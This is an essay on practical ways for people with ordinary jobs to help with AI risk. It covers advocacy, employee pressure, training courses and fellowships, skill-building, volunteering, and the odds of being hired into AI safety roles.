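Consumers can also put pressure on AI companies. QuitGPT, for example, asks people to stop using ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's conduct. If 100,000 people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose $24 million a year, less than 0.25% of its revenue of more than $10 billion. A boycott of that size would have to influence the company through bad publicity or by embarrassing staff and investors. Many people who leave will move to a competitor that is building equally powerful AI. That may still be worthwhile if the competitor behaves better, but it does little to slow the industry. It is unclear how much QuitGPT has changed OpenAI's decisions.

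Correcting misconceptions on social media, which Todd suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview, takes more steps to have an effect, because someone has to see the correction, believe it, and then act differently. Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues tested the early steps in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019) by showing people corrections of claims Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. The corrections made people's factual beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but didn't change how they felt about him.

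Opinions about AI may be easier to change than opinions about Trump. In a poll cited by 80,000 Hours, 51% of US voters trusted neither party to handle AI. But in 2025, getting supporters to call lawmakers was harder than winning public agreement. In one survey from that year, 81% of voters agreed that states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade", although the wording invited agreement.

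Online writing is probably most useful when it reaches a small, influential audience. 80,000 Hours notes that congressional staff and employees of leading AI companies spend a lot of time on Twitter and Substack, and thinks public attention may have influenced how companies test and document their models. A clear correction that 50 such people read could do more good than a popular post that thousands scroll past. Nobody has measured this, so the case for spending many hours on online writing is weak. Answering a friend's question accurately is much easier to justify because it takes so little time.

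### People whose present job gives them leverage

Employees of AI companies can put pressure on their employers that outsiders can't, because skilled staff are scarce and expensive to replace. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, but it has now agreed to let the US government use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI employees have also pressed their company for stronger wording against domestic surveillance in its agreement with the government, but experts say the agreement still leaves a lot of room for such surveillance.

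The largest recent effort is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A threat to resign gives them less direct power than it gave the Google staff, because they want governments to act, whereas Google could stop its project by itself. Their names still make it harder to dismiss concern about the pace of AI as ignorance of the technology.

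Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is fairly safe, but speaking up alone may not be. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. An employee considering speaking up alone has reason to weigh the influence they would lose as well as their salary.

### Whether advocacy can backfire

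Several groups often work on the same bill and all claim part of the credit, as they did in 2025. 80,000 Hours says opponents sometimes have a dozen chances to kill a bill, so good work can easily have no effect. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, had more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and got three offices to improve draft bills. It closed in 2025 when its funding ran out. One of its staff later wrote that they didn't really know what difference it had made.

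Harm is a more serious worry than wasted effort. Lawmakers have little time, and 80,000 Hours warns that even one badly run meeting can make other groups lose access or credibility. The former staff member thought this danger was exaggerated, at least among groups on the same side, and cited a congressman who attended one of the Center's events and later went to others on AI safety. One example is weak evidence, but the two views are compatible, since how well a meeting goes can affect whether a lawmaker wants another.

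Some people in the field think that certain protest groups do more harm than good, by making the cause look extreme or by turning AI safety into a partisan issue. PauseAI, by contrast, tells supporters to be bold and to leave out caveats unless someone asks, arguing that polite understatement makes a serious danger sound minor. Others who favour plain speaking add that the public has accepted warnings about extinction more readily than cautious strategists predicted, and that AI was going to become a political issue anyway. Boldness is easier to defend than dropping caveats, because a legislator who later discovers that a constituent hid an important doubt has a good reason to ignore the next message.

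80,000 Hours thinks that both approaches have costs. Careless messages can alienate allies, while overly cautious ones can understate the problem or miss an opportunity. It also says that most successful movements have had both insiders and outsiders. It opposes lawbreaking and violence, which it calls immoral and ineffective. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, two of the writers most worried about superintelligent AI, also say that only lawful means can prevent it.

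A volunteer's risk of doing harm depends mostly on the activity. A polite call to one's own senator is very unlikely to damage anyone else's access to that office. A volunteer who meets a legislator's staff and seems to speak for the AI safety field could damage that access, so they should first ask an experienced group what it is already requesting from the office.

### How volunteers compare with professionals

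Professional advocates can stay with a bill for years. California's first attempt at an AI safety law, SB-1047, appeared in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it seven months later. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two of the groups that had worked on it, were soon helping state senator Scott Wiener's office with a replacement. The new bill, SB-53, covered only the largest companies and dropped a requirement for outside audits. Negotiations over its definitions continued into the final hours before the legislature's September 2025 deadline. A volunteer with three hours a week could have phoned in support of the legislation at several points, but could hardly have taken part in the negotiations.

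The difference between professional and volunteer advocacy comes largely from relationships. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would rather an advocate "meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages". The Center for AI Policy averaged about four meetings a week with congressional staff, more than most volunteers could manage in a year. But a volunteer, unlike a professional from out of state, has a vote in the legislator's district. Lobbyists are more persuasive when voters ask for the same thing, so groups such as ControlAI work hard to get constituents to write to their legislators.

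In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI safety leaders rated advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. One former advocate estimated that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. These findings support taking an advocacy job, or paying for someone else to do one, more clearly than they support spending another hour posting online. They also suggest that a good use of a volunteer's limited time is to join a professional group's mailing list and call legislators the group identifies as undecided.

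## Learning, building skills and supporting the community

Calling undecided legislators takes a few hours a year at most. People who want to do more without changing jobs can spend some of their free time learning. 80,000 Hours has a guide for them, *How to get into AI safety in three months*. Its author had advised hundreds of people who wanted to work on AI risk, and kept recommending the same steps: read, find out what you are good at, do a project, talk to people in the field, and apply.

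Preparing in three months is optimistic for anyone with a full-time job. Someone who reads for 30 minutes a day, as the guide suggests, would read for about 46 hours in three months and 180 in a year. At that pace, the 20 to 200 hours of preparation that Todd recommends in 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* would take between six weeks and 13 months.

### Fitting the steps around a job

The essential reading takes a couple of dozen hours, spread over about seven weeks. By the end, the manager should be able to talk to someone at an AI safety conference for half an hour and show a grasp of the main problems and a few possible solutions. Employers also like candidates to have a tentative view of how fast AI will advance and which organisations have plausible plans.

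BlueDot Impact offers free online courses of 25 to 40 hours. People can take them part-time over several weeks or in one intensive week, which would fit into a week's annual leave.

People can test their fit for this work in a weekend or a few evenings. The manager might write about a think-tank report or host a small event, and someone who finds this miserable has quickly learned that similar work may not suit them. A longer side project gives employers work to judge. 80,000 Hours recently hired a man it had noticed through the AI safety careers platform he built, although he still had to pass a multi-stage assessment.

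Video calls with people in the field can fit into a lunch break. Trips to conferences, or to hubs such as London and San Francisco, are harder to arrange. Applications are probably the hardest to fit around a job. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on one application to MATS, a full-time research fellowship. At half an hour a day, that would take about six weeks. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on interviews with experienced professionals and employers, describes a candidate who went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

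### What the courses achieve

In 2022, BlueDot Impact ran a course on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. According to its *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 450 people applied and 342 received offers, at a cost of about £440 per student. Only 18 of the 342 were working on AI safety when they were accepted. By 2024 the number working on it roughly full-time was 123, or 36%.

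Most of that increase probably had little to do with the course. Of the 105 newcomers to the field, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in it. BlueDot credits the course with recruiting the other 20, who had no such plans. They were 6% of the people it accepted. At about £7,500 per recruit, the course would still be very cheap. But BlueDot kept no reliable record of attendance in 2022, so some of the 123 may have done little of the course.

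BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist, points out that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it got the figure. Thomas-Walters looked at 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part.

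Without a comparison, a programme that picks people who would have succeeded anyway looks the same as one that helps them succeed. At MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field. The same problem affects part-time programmes such as AI Safety Camp, which people can do alongside a job. The camp paid for an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that participants who seemed to make a lot of progress may not have needed the camp.

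Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, since the programmes already have their scores. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main aim is to get people into the field faster. In an earlier survey, 10% of its alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months. Speed is valuable if AI is advancing quickly, but a comparison with near misses could also measure the time saved. It wouldn't show whether an employer could have hired someone equally good.

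The better reason to take a course is that employers recommend it. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations named BlueDot's courses more often than any other training. Several thought a course plus one to three years of relevant experience could be enough for jobs outside technical research.

### Skills that an ordinary job can teach

Todd's primer lists skills he expects will both help with AI risk and keep people employable as AI improves. They include policy, communications, organisation-building, information security, machine-learning engineering and forecasting.

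Organisation-building is the easiest of these to learn in an ordinary job. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes chiefs of staff, chief operating officers and recruiting leads as hard to find. It recommends these roles to people who have managed teams or complex projects, especially at a growing start-up or non-profit. The operations manager could volunteer to run a hiring round at work. That may strengthen an application more than another 50 hours of reading, because the hiring managers in BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* mostly wanted people who could lead work independently.

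Security specialists and press officers can practise their main skill at work and learn about AI in the evenings. Policy skills are harder to learn outside government, a think tank or a public-affairs job, although anyone can read legislation and respond to a public consultation. Machine-learning engineering is hard to learn in spare half-hours unless someone already works with software. To practise forecasting, people need only questions with definite answers and an honest record of their guesses.

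The leaders in the survey had trouble finding Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI, so a few months of reading about AI could make a large difference for someone who already speaks Mandarin or has European citizenship.

### Whether a year of learning pays for itself

Todd thinks that spending a year to become 30% more productive is "probably a good deal". He reasons that AGI might arrive in three to five years and that unusually good opportunities to help would continue for one to ten years after that, for a total of 4 to 15 years.

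Suppose a year of learning makes someone 30% more productive afterwards but produces nothing else. If they have N useful years left, starting work at once gives N years' worth of work. Learning first gives 1.3 × (N − 1), which is larger only if N is more than about 4.3. With 4 years left, learning first gives 3.9 years' worth, a trivial loss. With 15 years left, it gives 18.2, a gain of about a fifth.

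So Todd is right across most of his range, provided the 30% gain is realistic. It has to come on top of whatever the person would have gained by working, since people usually get better at a job by doing it. If the extra gain is 10%, learning first is better only with more than 11 years left.

Evening study takes much less time, because 180 hours is only 9% of a 2,000-hour working year. Almost any gain is worthwhile if the person would otherwise have watched television, but the size of the gain matters more if they would have done useful volunteering. If 9% of the hours bring 9% of the benefit, the person becomes 2.7% more productive and the break-even point is still 4.3 years. Evening study breaks even sooner if the first hours teach the most, which seems likely for introductory reading.

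Short timelines weaken the case for learning first, but by less than one might expect. If there is an even chance of having 3 or 10 useful years, learning first gives an average of 7.15 years' worth of work, against 6.5 for starting at once. But some people argue that work matters most if AGI comes soon, because the world will be least prepared. Starting at once is better if a year's work in the short scenario is worth more than about four times a year's work in the long one. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd suggested that younger people should generally plan for somewhat longer timelines, while established professionals can focus on the short ones.

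A bigger worry is that AI may soon do the work people are learning to do. Anthropic says its AI, Claude, now writes 80% of the company's code. If a new skill's 30% advantage halved every year, the total gain would never exceed 0.6 of a year's work, so it would never make up for a full year spent learning. Coding looks most exposed. Managing people and earning officials' trust may hold their value for longer, and Todd expects people who can direct large numbers of AI agents to get much more done. The operations manager therefore has good reason to practise using AI tools at work, where practising takes no extra time.

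### Volunteering, mentoring and referrals

People with a useful skill can offer it now. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes volunteering as a freelance web designer for two organisations while continuing to take commercial work. Over about six months, Marais redesigned an events page for one and rebuilt the other's website. Both organisations got professional work for free, but by June Marais still had no paid contract. Marais had also heard of people being exploited, since newcomers often need unpaid experience and feel they should make sacrifices for the cause. Volunteers would have some protection if they agreed with the organisation on what they will deliver and when their work will end.

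Volunteers also take up staff time. At Forethought's budget of about $320,000 per employee, an hour of staff time costs $160. If three hours of volunteering require one hour of supervision, each volunteer hour has to be worth more than $53 before the organisation gains anything. A lawyer's contract review would easily be worth that much, but general help might not be. This may be one reason an experienced professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* found it hard to get in even after offering to volunteer.

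Mentors are in short supply, at least for research. Kidd says that MATS's mentors are volunteers and that strong ones seem much rarer than strong fellows. People without research experience can't do this mentoring, though they might help a new organisation's first manager. BlueDot also struggled to find enough discussion leaders in 2022. It now relies on people who work at least half-time and lead five to ten courses each, so it has fewer openings for someone with one free evening a week.

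A local group is easier to start because it needs no supervision from anyone else's staff. The operations manager could run a reading group for colleagues, who are unlikely to come across the university groups that bring many students into the field. It is unclear how many people go on to do useful work because of such groups, so a small trial makes more sense than a big commitment.

Referring a good candidate takes only a few minutes. 80,000 Hours searches for candidates on behalf of employers, and roughly half the people who get those jobs were never in its database. A referral helps most if the person has a scarce skill and wouldn't otherwise have applied.

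### When learning replaces acting

Reading about AI risk can feel like progress without leading to anything. Most of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had spent hundreds of hours on courses, conferences and applications. Some of that time was unavoidable, but setting a deadline helps. After 50 hours, for example, the operations manager could apply for a job or decide to stay in their current one and donate. Applying early also reveals missing skills that more reading might not.

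Following the news can also make people anxious. Todd warns that thinking about such high stakes every day "can be overwhelming". In a podcast episode on staying motivated, 80,000 Hours describes fear as an alarm that suits short bursts of action, and says people can't work productively in that state for months. People outside the field rarely need to react to AI news the same day, so a weekly summary is usually enough, along with an e-mail alert for jobs, since some applications close within a couple of weeks.

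### How hard the jobs are to get

The most common complaint is that organisations in the field call for more people but reject nearly everyone who applies. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage* gives the fullest recent figures: 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 received offers. Pivotal, another fellowship, estimates in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* that it accepts about one applicant in 29. SPAR, a part-time research programme, is less selective and accepted about 18% of applicants to the cohort that yeedrag joined.

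| Opening | Share accepted | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 course | 76% | 1.3 |
| SPAR, recent cohort | 18% | 6 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | 17 |
| Pivotal | 3.5% | 29 |
| One special projects job | 0.15% | 670 |

The last row comes from an employer interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*. Some hiring managers in that paper also reported plenty of strong candidates, yet positions stayed empty for months.

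Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked how a field with so many excellent applicants could be short of talent. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that many applicants with great credentials lack the skills or knowledge of the field that a job needs, and that organisations can't always manage more staff. Nick answered that technology companies hired and trained imperfect candidates during the pandemic because they really needed them. A shortage of managers does limit how many beginners an organisation can train, but an organisation that expects AGI within a few years also loses a lot by leaving a post empty.

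A single rejection is weak evidence about an applicant's ability. SPAR rejected yeedrag, then reversed the decision after two mentors asked what had happened. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior colleagues and initially judged one of the two who later did best to be "below average". Repeated rejections at the first stage are more informative, because a few applicants probably have a good chance of being accepted while most have very little.

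Pivotal's worked example shows how close the decision can be for someone with a job. An early-career professional has a 10% chance of a place, would give up £16,000 in pay, and would receive a £7,500 stipend plus career and altruistic benefits they value at £10,000. The expected gain is 10% of £1,500, or £150. Applying takes three hours, which cost £180 at £60 an hour, so even with £10 added for what they learn from applying, they have an expected loss of £20. If they value the benefits at £20,000 instead, they have an expected gain of £980, so the answer depends mostly on the applicant's guess at what those benefits are worth.

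The odds are a strong reason to apply before resigning. At least three of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* were supporting families when they left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the switch. The operations manager can keep earning and donating until an offer arrives. People who need time off work to make the move can apply for BlueDot's career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000.
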